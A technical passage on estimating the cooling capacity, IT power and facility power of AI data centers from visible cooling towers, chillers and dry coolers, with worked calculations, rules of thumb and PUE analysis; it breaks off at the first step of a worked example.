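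Air permits list flow figures like these because a tower's fan carries away tiny water droplets, called drift, whose minerals become dust when the water evaporates. NDEE calculates this pollution from the maximum flow and limits drift to 0.0005% of that flow, or about 0.7 gpm for all 28 cells. The flow figures are therefore maximums, and the towers may normally circulate less water.

### How chillers reduce the heat that a tower can take from the building

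Some buildings have cooling towers but no chillers. The towers' water absorbs the building's heat through a heat exchanger, so nearly all of the towers' capacity is available for that heat. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that Google's large campus in Belgium works this way. In buildings with chillers, the towers must also remove the heat from the electricity that runs the compressors.

Chillers and cooling towers are rated in different tons because a tower must also remove the heat from the chiller's compressor. A refrigeration ton is 12,000 Btu per hour, or 3,517 W, and measures the heat that a chiller takes from the building. A tower ton is 15,000 Btu per hour, including 3,000 that JMP describes as the average heat from the compressor. By this convention, 12,000 / 15,000 = 80% of a tower's capacity removes the building's own heat when chillers are running. The towers at one Omaha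 building have a capacity of 106 MW, so they could then remove about 85 MW of the building's heat.

The convention is out of date for efficient chillers. Airreps' *EWP 11 Heat Balance* (2022), a technical note from a firm in Bellevue, Washington, calls the ratio of 1.25 between the two tons "no longer valid". The ratio implies that a chiller removes four units of heat for each unit of electricity. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the figure for large water-cooled chillers at around seven, although it varies with the weather and the water temperatures. The towers then have to remove 1 + 1/7 = 1.14 units of heat for each unit from the building:

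| Cooling arrangement | Share of tower capacity that serves the building | Building heat removed by 106 MW of towers |
|---|---|---|
| No chillers | 100% | 106 MW |
| Chillers that remove 7 units of heat per unit of electricity | 88% | 93 MW |
| Chillers that remove 4 units of heat per unit of electricity | 80% | 85 MW |

Many Google sites with chillers can bypass them when the weather allows. This saves electricity but doesn't usually change the capacity estimate, because the chillers are most likely to run on the hottest and most humid days, when the site needs its full capacity.

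Chillers that work with cooling towers are indoors, so an analyst usually needs other evidence of whether a building has them. At Omaha, the fact sheet lists seven smaller backup generators per building, one for each tower, labeled "CG". Each burns up to 20.6 million Btu of fuel an hour, enough to generate a little over 2 MW of electricity. If a chiller removes seven units of heat per unit of electricity, one matched to a 15.1 MW tower would remove 13.2 MW of heat from the building and use 1.9 MW of electricity. Each generator is therefore about the right size to run one chiller and some pumps and fans. This is only weak evidence that the buildings have chillers, because NDEE doesn't explain the label.

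### Rules of thumb for each cell

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that a large data center tower can typically cool 7 to 8 MW, with a common flow of around 5,000 gpm. At a 10 °F drop, that flow carries away 7.3 MW of heat. Their "tower" is about the same size as one cell at Omaha, so an analyst should check how many fans the tower in a rule of thumb has before using the rule.

They also describe a Google campus where three data centers with a combined IT load of about 200 MW share 28 cells, and calculate about 7 MW per cell. This is close to the 7.6 MW at Omaha, but it is IT load divided by the number of cells, whereas the Omaha figure is the heat that a cell can remove. If the campus runs chillers that remove seven units of heat per unit of electricity, its cells have to remove at least 229 MW, or 8.2 MW each. If some of the cells are spares, each cell in use has to remove more.

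The agreement is reassuring but doesn't prove that the rule works elsewhere, since both examples are Google sites and may use similar towers. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that each tower at Tesla's data center in Austin, Texas, can cool more than 10 MW. Each tower serves one chiller. If each has two cells, the capacity per fan could be lower than at Omaha.

Smaller cells are also common. A Marley catalog page lists models rated at 873 to 1,102 tons per cell. If these are tower tons, each cell removes 3.8 to 4.8 MW of heat. Fourteen of the smallest cells would then remove about 54 MW, roughly half as much as the 14 cells at one Omaha building, though counting cells alone would give the same estimate for both.

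Measuring the fans largely solves this problem. At the same air speed and enthalpy gain, capacity grows with the area of the fan and therefore with the square of its diameter. The Omaha cells have 7.6 MW for a diameter of 5.5 m, which gives a convenient rule:

Capacity of a cell in MW ≈ (fan diameter in meters)² / 4

| Fan diameter | Fan area | Approximate capacity at a 10 °F drop |
|---|---|---|
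| 3 m | 7.1 m² | 2.2 MW |
| 4 m | 12.6 m² | 4.0 MW |
| 5.5 m | 23.8 m² | 7.6 MW |
| 7 m | 38.5 m² | 12.2 MW |

This rule comes from a single site, so it is only a starting point. The Marley catalog offers a rough check. Its cells are about 4.2 m wide, so their fans can't be much wider than 4 m. The rule gives 4.0 MW for a 4 m fan, which is within the catalog's range.

For a 5.5 m fan in an image with 30 cm pixels, a one-pixel error in the diameter would change the result to 6.8 or 8.4 MW.

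Cells that look the same from above can also have different capacities. Four of the Marley models have the same footprint, but their ratings rise 19%, from 873 to 1,035 tons, as the fan motor grows 88%, from 40 to 75 horsepower. Capacity rises less than motor power because the power a fan needs increases with the cube of its airflow, so the larger motor moves only about 23% more air.

Barth and colleagues note that a tower's capacity depends strongly on the volume of fill as well as the airflow. A cell's footprint gives some idea of how much fill it can hold, but satellite images don't show the fill's depth. Of the two Marley models with a 75-horsepower motor, one has a footprint about 18% larger but only 6% more capacity. Measuring the footprint as well as the fan is therefore useful, but a larger footprint alone doesn't justify a proportionally larger capacity estimate.

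In its July 2026 notice *Westwood Solutions LLC*, the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment proposes to let Google add 24 two-cell towers in Omaha. The notice doesn't give their water flow. If the new cells match the existing ones, the 48 cells would add about 363 MW of heat removal at a 10 °F drop. If they have 4 m fans instead, the rule gives about 192 MW. Once the fans are installed, an analyst can measure them to see which estimate is closer.

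The rule applies only to cooling towers, because dry equipment with fans of similar size removes much less heat per fan.

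## Air-cooled chillers and dry coolers: from fan counts to megawatts

An air-cooled chiller with 18 small fans can remove about 2 MW of heat from a data center's water on a hot day, or roughly 110 kW per fan. A dry cooler with the same fans can remove nearly as much heat per fan when the outside air is 20 °C colder than the liquid, but none when the air is as warm as the liquid.

### Why the number of fans predicts a chiller's capacity

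The refrigerant in a chiller absorbs the building's heat in the evaporator and releases it to the air in the condenser, a set of coils near the fans. An expansion valve then lowers the pressure, which makes the refrigerant cold enough to absorb heat again.

The compressor's heat leaves through the condenser too:

Heat rejection = cooling capacity + electrical power

Each fan moves a limited volume of air over a limited area of coil, and a kilogram of air absorbs only about 1 kJ for each degree it warms. Manufacturers therefore usually increase a chiller's capacity by adding coils and fans, which makes the unit longer.

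Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues give figures for a modern chiller from the catalogue of Schneider Electric, a French equipment maker. The largest model has 18 fans, a cooling capacity of 2 MW and an electrical power of 500 kW. These figures apply when the outside air is at 35 °C and the chiller cools water from 30 °C to 20 °C. For each fan:

1. The cooling capacity is 2,000 / 18 = 111 kW.
2. The heat rejection is (2,000 + 500) / 18 = 139 kW.

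A rough calculation shows why a fan of this kind can't remove much more than 139 kW. If the fan is 0.9 m wide and air passes through it at 10 m/s, its area is 0.64 m² and it moves 6.4 m³ of air per second, or about 7 kg. To carry away that much heat, the air has to warm by about 20 °C, from 35 °C to 55 °C, so the refrigerant must be hotter than 55 °C.

Carrying twice as much heat in the same airflow would require air leaving at 75 °C and even hotter refrigerant, which would take far more compressor power. Using larger or faster fans is an easier way to increase the heat removed per fan.

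Estimating capacity from airflow, as in this calculation, gives the unit's total heat rejection. For the Schneider unit, only 2,000 / 2,500 = 80% of that heat comes from the building.

### Epoch AI's regression on catalogue data

Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and used them to relate capacity to features visible in an image. For an air-cooled chiller, it estimates cooling capacity from the number of fans using a regression, a formula fitted to many data points that gives the typical value of one quantity for a given value of another. Across all types of equipment, the regression inputs also include fan diameter and the floor space of the unit.

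The Schneider unit gives a cruder rule for quick estimates. It comes from a single product and isn't Epoch AI's own equation:

Cooling capacity of a chiller in MW ≈ 0.11 × number of fans

By this rule, a chiller with 24 fans, like those at Stargate Abilene, has a capacity of about 2.7 MW. A hall with 74 of them would have 74 × 2.7 ≈ 200 MW of cooling capacity. Other sites have smaller units: Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that 121 chillers support 200 MW, or about 1.65 MW each.

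The rule assumes small fans, but some manufacturers are moving to larger ones. Refindustry, a trade publication, reports that Schneider's newer XCA range has large-diameter fans and capacities of about 1.2 to 2.5 MW. A 1.25 m fan has nearly twice the area of a 0.9 m fan, so counting it as a small fan could nearly halve the estimate. An analyst can identify larger fans from the distance between the centers of neighboring fans, which is easier to measure than the fans themselves.

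V-shaped coils extend down into the unit, so two chillers with the same footprint and fan count can have different coil areas.

Epoch AI warns that a unit's actual capacity can be up to twice as high or half as high as its model predicts, depending on the operating point the designers chose. TechSpot, a technology news site, attributes this spread to fan speed, but air and water temperatures also matter. A designer who runs the fans 20% slower to reduce noise cuts airflow by 20% and fan power by about half, since fan power varies with the cube of the airflow.

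For a 24-fan chiller, a factor of two in each direction gives a range of 1.3 to 5.3 MW. The top of that range is implausible for current products. Trane's *High-Performance Chillers for High-Density Data Centers* (2025) lists a maximum of about 3 MW for the model the company presents as its highest-capacity design, and Johnson Controls offers up to 3.5 MW in a single chiller. A range of 1.3 to 3.5 MW is therefore more realistic, unless what looks like one unit is several machines placed end to end.

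Comparisons between buildings on one campus are more reliable than estimates for a single building. If the chillers come from the same product line and the buildings use the same water temperatures, most of the error affects every building equally. In a May 2026 record for Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI notes that the building design is the same but the chillers are slightly larger. It infers that the building holds the same number of servers, each using slightly more power, which fits Nvidia's newer B300 chips.

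### How air and water temperatures change the rating

A chiller's capacity depends on the temperatures of the outside air and of the water it supplies. In an example energy calculation for a data center with air-cooled chillers, ASHRAE adjusts the chillers' capacity for the water temperature and for each hour's outdoor temperature.

A condenser releases less heat in hotter air, because the heat flow depends on how much hotter the refrigerant is than the incoming air. If the refrigerant condenses at 60 °C, it is 25 °C hotter than 35 °C air but only 15 °C hotter than 45 °C air, so the same coil would release 40% less heat at the higher air temperature. In practice, the compressor can raise the refrigerant's temperature, which reduces the loss of capacity but uses more electricity.

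A chiller can provide more cooling when it supplies warmer water. The refrigerant can then evaporate at a higher pressure, where its vapor is denser, so the compressor moves more of it with each turn.

Trane's *High-Efficiency Cooling for the 1GW AI Factory*, a reference design for a site in Albuquerque, New Mexico, shows how much difference this makes. The design assumes a maximum air temperature of 40 °C and has two water loops, a cooler one for air-cooled equipment and a warmer one for liquid-cooled chips:

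| | Cooler loop | Warmer loop |
|---|---|---|
| Water leaving the chillers | 22 °C | 26 °C |
| Water returning to the chillers | 32 °C | 36 °C |
| Load per chiller | 2.75 MW | 2.93 MW |
| Total load | 13.74 MW | 102.4 MW |

With water 4 °C warmer, each chiller carries 6.5% more load, or about 1.6% per degree. This is only a rough guide to the effect of temperature, because the figures are planned loads, not maximum capacities. Dividing the total loads by the loads per chiller gives almost exactly 5 and 35 chillers, so the designers apparently split each load equally among a whole number of chillers. This may leave each chiller a little spare capacity.

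Older data centers often used much colder water. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe a traditional design that supplies water at 7 °C, a temperature inherited from office buildings. If capacity kept changing by 1.6% per degree, a chiller supplying water at 7 °C would have about a quarter less capacity than the same machine at 22 °C. This estimate extends a trend far beyond the two points it is based on, but it shows why a rating for office use can understate the chiller's capacity at an AI site.

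Manufacturers can also deliberately give the same machine different ratings. Trane compares one of its chillers at two ratings. With each chiller at its full 850 tons (2.99 MW), a site needs fewer chillers and less land. At 730 tons (2.57 MW), each chiller runs more efficiently because the refrigerant doesn't have to be as hot to release the smaller amount of heat. Trane advises designers to consider how much generator power they can spare for cooling. A site with little generator power might therefore have more chillers than its heat load would otherwise require, and an estimate based on the chillers visible in a satellite image would be too high.

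Using 730 tons instead of 850 lowers the capacity by 14%. Including the rough estimate for colder water would lower it by about 35% in total, yet the machine would look the same.

The air around a chiller can also be much hotter than the reported temperature. Chillers packed closely together, or in a sheltered spot on a roof, draw in some of the hot air that they and nearby units blow out. Trane advertises another of its chillers for the hottest "rooftop microclimates" and says it works at up to 145 °F (63 °C), which is hotter than any air temperature recorded at a weather station. The right design temperature for a dense array may therefore be several degrees above the local record.

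The capacity range in a catalogue title is a poor substitute for a rating at known temperatures. Schneider Electric's *XRAC* (2023), a data sheet for what is probably the range that includes the 18-fan unit, gives 600 to 2,000 kW. Schneider Electric's *Uniflair Air Cooled and Free Cooling Extra Large Chillers* (2025), a brochure for the XRAC range and a related one called XRAF, gives 300 to 1,500 kW. If the top of each range were taken as the capacity of the largest unit, one estimate would be a third higher than the other. The two titles may cover different models or use different temperatures.

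Watching the fans doesn't show how hard a chiller is working, either. The Trane machine has two refrigerant circuits of 425 tons each. Supplying 425 tons with both circuits at about half load uses about 33% less power than supplying it with one circuit at full load. Trane recommends the same approach for groups of chillers, so all the units may be running well below capacity.

### The dry-cooler equation

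A dry cooler has no compressor, so it can't make the liquid any colder than the outside air. Its capacity follows from one equation:

Heat = effectiveness × heat-capacity flow of the air × (entering liquid temperature − air temperature)

The heat-capacity flow is the heat the air absorbs each second for each degree it warms. It equals the mass of air the fans move each second times about 1 kJ per kilogram per degree. The air can't leave hotter than the liquid that enters, so the temperature difference between the entering liquid and the entering air limits how much heat the coil can transfer. Effectiveness is the heat the coil transfers as a share of that limit.

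Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues give an effectiveness of 0.6 to 0.7 for the large water coils that cool the air inside data centers. Outdoor coils work the same way, so 0.65 is a reasonable assumption for a dry cooler. This form of the equation also assumes that the liquid's heat-capacity flow is at least as large as the air's.

The 0.9 m fan from the chiller example moves about 7 kg of air per second, which absorbs 7 kW per degree. At an effectiveness of 0.65, it removes about 4.55 kW for each degree between the liquid and the air:

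| Liquid hotter than air by | Heat per fan | Unit with 24 fans |
|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 0 | 0 |
| 5 °C | 23 kW | 0.5 MW |
| 10 °C | 46 kW | 1.1 MW |
| 15 °C | 68 kW | 1.6 MW |
| 20 °C | 91 kW | 2.2 MW |

According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, the largest dry coolers remove up to 2 MW of heat but need more than 20 fans, or a little under 100 kW per fan. They don't give the temperatures, but these can be estimated from the equation. To remove 2 MW, a unit with 22 of these fans would have to remove 91 kW per fan, which requires liquid 20 °C hotter than the air. On a 35 °C day, the liquid would have to arrive at 55 °C. If it arrived at 45 °C, the same unit would remove only about 1 MW. A dry cooler's rating is therefore of little use without the temperatures it assumes.

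Dry coolers can't cool water when the outside air is hotter than the water. In Trane's design for Albuquerque, the warmer of the two loops returns water at 36 °C, but the outside air can reach 40 °C, and when it does, a dry cooler would heat the water. With hotter liquid loops, dry coolers can work even in summer.

Dry coolers also lose capacity at altitude because the air is thinner. In Albuquerque, at 1,619 m, air is about 18% less dense than at sea level. A fan turning at the same speed moves about 18% less air by weight, so a dry cooler loses nearly that much capacity.

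Mistaking a dry cooler for a chiller can more than double the estimate. Under the simple rule, a chiller with 24 fans would have 2.7 MW of cooling capacity, while a dry cooler with the same number of fans would have 1.1 MW if the liquid is 10 °C hotter than the air.

Some chillers can also work like dry coolers in cool weather. Schneider Electric's *Extreme High Temperature Chillers* shows one with a second set of coils for free cooling, which means cooling with outside air instead of compressors. Its capacity on the hottest days still depends on the compressors and condenser, so an analyst should count it as a chiller.

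### Large arrays of dry coolers

Some AI sites have arrays of dry coolers with fans several meters wide, which Epoch AI calls air-cooled condensers. For these, fan area is a better guide than the number of fans. The 0.9 m fan removes 4.55 kW per degree from an area of 0.64 m², which gives:

Heat per fan in kW ≈ 7 × fan area in m² × temperature difference in °C

By this rule, a 5.5 m fan with an area of 23.8 m² removes about 1.7 MW of heat when the liquid is 10 °C hotter than the air, and 3.3 MW when it is 20 °C hotter. A cooling tower cell with a fan of the same size removes about 7.6 MW, because evaporation lets each kilogram of air carry away much more heat. Epoch AI mistakenly applied its cooling tower model to the dry coolers at the Fairwater site in Wisconsin and got an estimate of 1.5 GW, which it recognized as unrealistic for a building of that size.

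The dry coolers at Colossus 2 offer a rough check on the rule. Epoch AI expects the owner to add three more arrays, each described as "6x24", which would add about 540 MW together with other cooling equipment already under construction. If "6x24" means 144 fans, the three arrays have 432 fans, and each fan can account for at most 540 / 432 = 1.25 MW. Under the rule, a fan would have to be 3.9 m wide to remove that much heat at a temperature difference of 15 °C. An analyst can measure the fans once they are in place. If they are smaller, the other equipment probably supplies a larger share of the 540 MW, or the liquid is hotter.

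### Adiabatic pads

Both types of machine can have adiabatic pads, which are wet, porous pads in front of the coils. As the fans pull air through the pads, some of the water evaporates and cools the air toward its wet-bulb temperature, the limit that also applies to cooling towers. The fluid in the coils stays separate from the water on the pads. Operators can turn the water off when the air is already cool or too humid for evaporation to help much.

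Suppose liquid enters a dry cooler at 45 °C, and the pad closes three-quarters of the gap between the air temperature and the wet-bulb temperature:

| | Dry climate | Humid climate |
|---|---|---|
| Outside air | 40 °C | 33 °C |
| Wet-bulb temperature | 20 °C | 27 °C |
| Air after the pad | 25 °C | 28.5 °C |
| Heat per 0.9 m fan without the pad | 23 kW | 55 kW |
| Heat per 0.9 m fan with the pad | 91 kW | 75 kW |

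The pad quadruples the dry cooler's capacity in the dry climate but adds only 38% in the humid one. These figures ignore the pad's resistance to airflow, which reduces the gain somewhat.

A chiller gains less capacity from cooler air than a dry cooler does, because its refrigerant is already much hotter than the air. If the refrigerant condenses at 60 °C, cooling the air from 40 °C to 25 °C increases the temperature difference by 75%, from 20 °C to 35 °C. The compressor may not be large enough to use all of that increase.

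Trane says a designer can use the pads either to buy fewer chillers or to buy the same number and use less electricity. If the designer bought fewer chillers, an analyst who counts the fans and assumes dry operation will underestimate the site's capacity. The analyst can't tell from the fan count alone which option the designer chose.

Pads usually cover the sides of a unit, where the air enters, so an image taken from directly above seldom shows them, though ground-level photographs may. Pads are unlikely if the operator says its cooling uses no water.

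### Rules of thumb

Floor area can be used to estimate a unit's capacity when an image is too blurry to show separate fans. If the fans are 1.2 m apart in both directions, each takes up about 1.4 m² of floor area. At 111 kW per fan, a chiller has about 77 kW of cooling capacity per square meter, so a 14.4 m by 2.4 m unit would have about 2.7 MW of cooling capacity. The floor areas below are based on this spacing and don't come from the manufacturers. A dash means there is no firm figure.

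| Equipment | Fans | Floor area | Cooling capacity | Design point | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider Electric chiller | 18 | 26 m² | 2.0 MW | Air at 35 °C, water cooled from 30 to 20 °C | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues |
| Chiller with 24 small fans | 24 | 35 m² | 2.7 MW | Same as above | Scaled from the Schneider unit |
| Trane chiller, cooler loop | – | – | 2.75 MW (planned load) | Air at 40 °C, water cooled from 32 to 22 °C, altitude 1,619 m | Trane |
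| Trane chiller, warmer loop | – | – | 2.93 MW (planned load) | Air at 40 °C, water cooled from 36 to 26 °C, altitude 1,619 m | Trane |
| Johnson Controls chiller | – | – | Up to 3.5 MW | – | Johnson Controls |
| Largest dry coolers | More than 20 | 30 m² or more | Up to 2 MW | – | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues |
| Dry cooler with 24 small fans | 24 | 35 m² | 1.1 MW | Liquid 10 °C hotter than air | Calculated from the equation |
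| Dry cooler with 24 small fans | 24 | 35 m² | 2.2 MW | Liquid 20 °C hotter than air | Calculated from the equation |

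## From cooling capacity to IT power and facility power

A building with 48 MW of cooling capacity probably has between 33 and 46 MW of IT power. The estimate depends mostly on how many cooling units are spares, which an image can't show.

Epoch AI uses two formulas for this step:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Both steps are needed because the cooling load is larger than IT power but smaller than facility power.

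The input to the formulas is the heat that the units can remove from the building. Cooling towers that serve chillers also reject heat from the compressors, so the analyst first has to subtract that heat from the towers' capacity, as in the Omaha calculation.

### What the cooling overhead includes

Everything in the following table counts toward facility power, but only some of it adds to the cooling load:

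| Equipment | Part of IT power? | Adds to the cooling load? |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, storage and switches, with their own fans and power supplies | Yes | Yes |
| Indoor batteries and distribution units (electrical losses) | No | Yes |
| Lighting | No | Yes |
| Indoor cooling fans and pumps | No | Mostly |
| Chiller compressors and outdoor fans | No | No |
| Outdoor transformers (electrical losses) | No | No |

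Buildings differ in how they cool their electrical rooms. Trane offers an indoor air handler for these rooms that can run on the site's chilled water, in which case heat from electrical losses in the room adds to the load on the chillers. If the room had its own small air conditioner instead, those losses would not add to the chiller load.

Epoch AI's description of its method gives no number for the cooling overhead, but it implies that the overhead must be above 1 and below the peak PUE. A narrower range follows from the rule of thumb that electrical losses, lighting and other minor uses make up 20–40% of the power used outside the IT equipment. For every 100 MW of IT power, that is 8 to 16 MW at a peak PUE of 1.4 and 4 to 8 MW at 1.2.

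Indoor fans and pumps add a little more. In Trane's design for Albuquerque, fan walls cool the air in the halls, and coolant distribution units pump liquid to the chips. The fan walls use power equal to less than 6% of the heat they remove, and the distribution units less than 2%. The fan walls' loop carries about 12% of the design's load, so the two together add at most about 2.5%. In a hall cooled only by air, the fan walls could add up to 6%.

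Adding these figures gives an overhead of about 1.06 to 1.22. Part of the electrical loss occurs outdoors, so 1.05 to 1.2 is a reasonable working range, with 1.1 as a middle value for a mostly liquid-cooled building.

It is easy to forget to divide cooling capacity by the overhead. In its record for Colossus 2, Epoch AI estimates that the cooling equipment in June 2026 could support about 850 MW of IT power, then adds 540 MW of future cooling capacity for a total of 1,390 MW. If the 540 MW is the heat that the new equipment can remove, an overhead of 1.1 would reduce it to 491 MW of IT power. The total is correct only if Epoch AI had already divided the 540 MW figure by the overhead.

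### Why peak PUE is higher than the yearly figure

Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (companies such as Google and Amazon that run their own very large data centers) and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has evidence for a different value at a particular site. With 100 MW of IT power, facility power would be 120 MW under the first default and 140 MW under the second.

The higher default, 1.395, is the average of two figures, as Epoch AI explains in its breakdown of power use. The Uptime Institute, which surveys and certifies data centers, reports an average of 1.44 for sites of at least 30 MW. SemiAnalysis uses 1.35 for a typical colocation data center, a building whose owner rents space to other companies.

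Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues criticize the Uptime Institute's industry-wide average because its survey largely excludes hyperscalers. This matters less here because the 1.4 default is for non-hyperscale operators. A more serious weakness is that PUE surveys normally collect yearly averages, and Epoch AI does not adjust them upward to estimate peak PUE. Older buildings in the survey may counter this by raising the average.

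There is less evidence for 1.2. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centers in 2025, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put Meta at around 1.1 and Microsoft and Amazon at around 1.15. Epoch AI rounds figures like these up to allow for hot days, but it shows no calculation for the size of the increase.

Hyperscalers reach yearly average PUEs near 1.1 partly by cooling with outside air whenever the weather allows. In some climates, Meta turns on extra air conditioners on the warmest summer days. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think its PUE on those days is probably well above its average of 1.08.

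Suppose a building uses a steady 100 MW of IT power and needs another 7 MW for everything else during 90% of the year. During the other 10%, its chillers run and the non-IT load rises to 35 MW. That load averages 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 35 = 9.8 MW, so the yearly PUE is about 1.10 and the peak PUE is 1.35. An analyst who multiplied IT power by the yearly PUE would estimate 110 MW of facility power, but the site needs 135 MW at its peak. Dividing 135 MW by the yearly PUE would give 123 MW of IT power, which is 23% too much.

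Peak PUE can also be estimated by adding up the equipment's power use and losses. The calculation below assumes 100 MW of IT power and an overhead of 1.12, so the cooling system has to remove 112 MW of heat. It also assumes that outdoor transformers lose 1 MW and that tower fans and their pumps use 3 MW. For each megawatt of electricity, the air-cooled chillers remove 4 MW of heat, as the 18-fan Schneider unit does at 35 °C, and the water-cooled chillers remove 7 MW.

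| Cooling on the hottest day | Electricity for outdoor fans, tower pumps and chillers | Facility power | Peak PUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled chillers | 28 MW | 141 MW | 1.41 |
| Water-cooled chillers with towers | 19 MW | 132 MW | 1.32 |
| Towers without chillers | 3 MW | 116 MW | 1.16 |

The default of 1.4 fits a building with air-cooled chillers well. The default of 1.2 fits a hyperscaler whose towers work without chillers, but it may be too low for one that runs chillers on hot afternoons. Even with a more efficient electrical system and an overhead of 1.07, the second row would be about 1.26.

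Trane's brochure provides a rough check. Trane claims that separate warm and cool water loops improve the cooling system by 14% and free 35 MW at a 1 GW site. If the 14% is a reduction in the cooling system's power use, the system would use 250 MW with one loop and 215 MW with two. Trane doesn't say whether the 1 GW is IT power or facility power, but in either case cooling alone would raise the peak PUE above 1.2.

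The type of cooling is therefore a better guide to the ratio of facility power to IT power than the owner's name. A hyperscaler that rents a colocation building uses that building's chillers, so 1.4 is the safer assumption. The 96 sites that Epoch AI covers total 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power, a ratio of 1.30, which is midway between the two defaults.

### Spare units

Engineers write N for the number of units that the full load requires. N+1 means one spare, N+2 means two, and 2N means a complete second set.

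Data-center standards set a minimum for spare equipment. Tier 3 of the Uptime Institute's classification requires that staff be able to take any piece of cooling or power equipment out of service for maintenance without stopping the servers. In practice, each group of chillers needs at least one spare. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that such buildings typically have one or two more indoor cooling units than they need (N+1 or N+2) and twice the connecting pipes (2N).

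A label such as N+1 doesn't say what share of the capacity is spare, because that depends on the size of the group:

| Installed units in one group | Spare share at N+1 | Spare share at N+2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 40% |
| 7 | 14% | 29% |
| 12 | 8% | 17% |
| 24 | 4% | 8% |

The number of spare chillers depends on how the chillers are grouped as well as on the redundancy label. Under N+1, 24 chillers that share one set of pipes include one spare, while four separate groups of six include four spares, one per group. Pipes are often hidden underground or under steel platforms, but gaps between rows, separate pump houses and construction photographs may show where one group ends.

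Operators can also share spares between groups of chillers. Trane's design has "swing" chillers that can serve either of its two water loops. Its planned load works out to 40 chillers, 5 on the cooler loop and 35 on the warmer one. Separate spares for each loop would bring the total to at least 42, while a single shared spare would bring it to 41. Trane doesn't give the number of swing chillers, but sharing spares this way can keep them to a small fraction of a large plant's chillers.

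An analyst can't identify spare chillers by looking for idle fans, since operators may run all the chillers at part load to save electricity. Spare power equipment isn't a reliable clue either. Schneider Electric's *EcoStruxure™ Reference Design 100* has a full duplicate set of generators for its cooling equipment, but the extra generators add no cooling capacity.

Some sites store cold water in tanks, which can keep the servers cool for a while if the chillers stop. Trane's chiller needs 160 seconds to return to 80% of full load after a power failure, and a tank can supply cooling during that time. A tank can't replace a chiller that is out of service for a week, so an operator with tanks may still want spare chillers.

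The number of spares is hard to infer from the totals, as Google's buildings show. Each existing Omaha building has seven towers, and Epoch AI estimates its IT power at 79 MW. Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)* describes a similar site in Iowa, where the third building also has seven towers and the three buildings have 237 MW in total, an average of 79 MW each.

If the towers match those at Omaha, each building has about 106 MW of tower capacity. If one of the seven towers is a spare and the building has no chillers, the other six can remove 91 MW, which gives a plausible overhead of 91 / 79 = 1.15. If the building has chillers that remove seven units of heat per unit of electricity, all seven towers can remove 93 MW in addition to the chillers' own heat, for an overhead of 1.17. A building with a spare tower and no chillers therefore fits as well as one with chillers and no spare.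 The 79 MW also isn't independent evidence, because Epoch AI used its cooling model as one of the inputs at Omaha.

### Whether Epoch AI's formula allows for spares

The formula counts every cooling unit at full capacity, with no adjustment for spares. It would therefore overestimate IT power at any site that has spares if the capacities came straight from a catalogue.

However, Epoch AI also tuned its model using reference data, which can correct for spares implicitly. Suppose every reference site had 24 chillers of 2 MW each, including four spares, and an overhead of 1.1. Each site would then have 20 × 2 / 1.1 = 36.4 MW of IT power. A model tuned to these sites would assign about 1.5 MW to each visible chiller, and so would correctly give 36.4 MW for 24 chillers. An analyst who subtracted the four spares before applying the model would get 30.3 MW, which is 17% too low.

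The correction is probably partial. Some of Epoch AI's reference values are IT power estimated from the number of chips, and these reflect whatever spares those sites had. In two other cases, the reference value was the cooling capacity itself, which includes the spares.

At Colossus 2, subtracting spare chillers would have made the estimate worse. SemiAnalysis counted 119 air-cooled chillers on August 22, 2025, and put their capacity at roughly 200 MW, enough for about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Epoch AI has a matching estimate for 121 chillers, dated September 8. A later company filing listed the "compute power" of the first group of 110,000 chips as about 210 MW. Epoch AI interprets this figure as covering only the servers. It adds switches and other shared equipment to get 239 MW of IT power for October.

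If the 121 chillers carried all of that load, each had to remove at least 239 / 121 = 1.98 MW, rather than the 1.65 MW in the estimate. At an overhead of 1.1, each had to remove 2.17 MW, or 2.41 MW if 12 of the chillers were spares. Large chillers can reach all three figures, so the site's chillers could have been bigger than assumed, with or without spares. The owner may also have added chillers between the September image and October. By June 2026, the estimate from cooling was still lower than the one based on the filing, at about 850 MW against 946 MW.

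This suggests that an analyst who uses catalogue capacities should subtract at least one unit per separate group from the count to allow for spares. An analyst who uses a model fitted to the IT power of real sites should use the full count, unless a permit or drawing shows an unusual number of spares.

### Hot days, future phases and mixed loads

Cooling units that sit idle in winter aren't spare if the site needs them in summer. The analyst should therefore use each unit's capacity at the hottest day's temperature and count all the units needed to cool the load at that temperature.

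Hotter air lowers a chiller's capacity and efficiency. A site designed for 40 °C can therefore have a lower IT power and a higher peak PUE than a catalogue rating at 35 °C suggests.

Operators can, however, delay buying some of the equipment for a future phase, because the present computers don't need it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a building in Inner Mongolia that was structurally complete in February 2025, except for several cooling towers that the operator installed later. The towers were there by March 2026, but a crane still stood over the building and no water vapor was visible above the towers. Epoch AI didn't count the building as operational until May.

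Even a working building may have cooling for racks that are still empty. Epoch AI multiplies the chip capacity of the Horinger buildings by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the wider area. For Building 6, which could reportedly hold 100,000 AI chips, Epoch AI projects an increase of 135 MW in IT power. Full racks would need about 135 / 0.76 = 178 MW, so an uncorrected estimate from cooling equipment sized for full racks would be about a third too high. But the 76% is an average for the whole area, and the share in a single building could be very different.

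A mixed liquid and air load can also lead to extra equipment. Trane recommends separate loops where the operator knows the split between liquid and air in advance and expects it to stay the same. An operator who doesn't know which chips the hall will hold may size each loop for the worst case. If liquid could carry 70% to 90% of a 100 MW heat load, the liquid loop needs 90 MW of capacity and the air loop 30 MW, for a total of 120 MW, although the hall never produces more than 100 MW of heat. Chillers that can switch between loops remove much of this excess.

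The difference in water temperature matters less. In Trane's design, 40 chillers at the warmer loop's 2.93 MW each would give 117 MW, 1% more than the planned 116 MW.

### A worked example

An invented building has 24 air-cooled chillers with 18 small fans each. The design temperature is 35 °C.

1. The analyst counts 24 × 18 = 432 fans.
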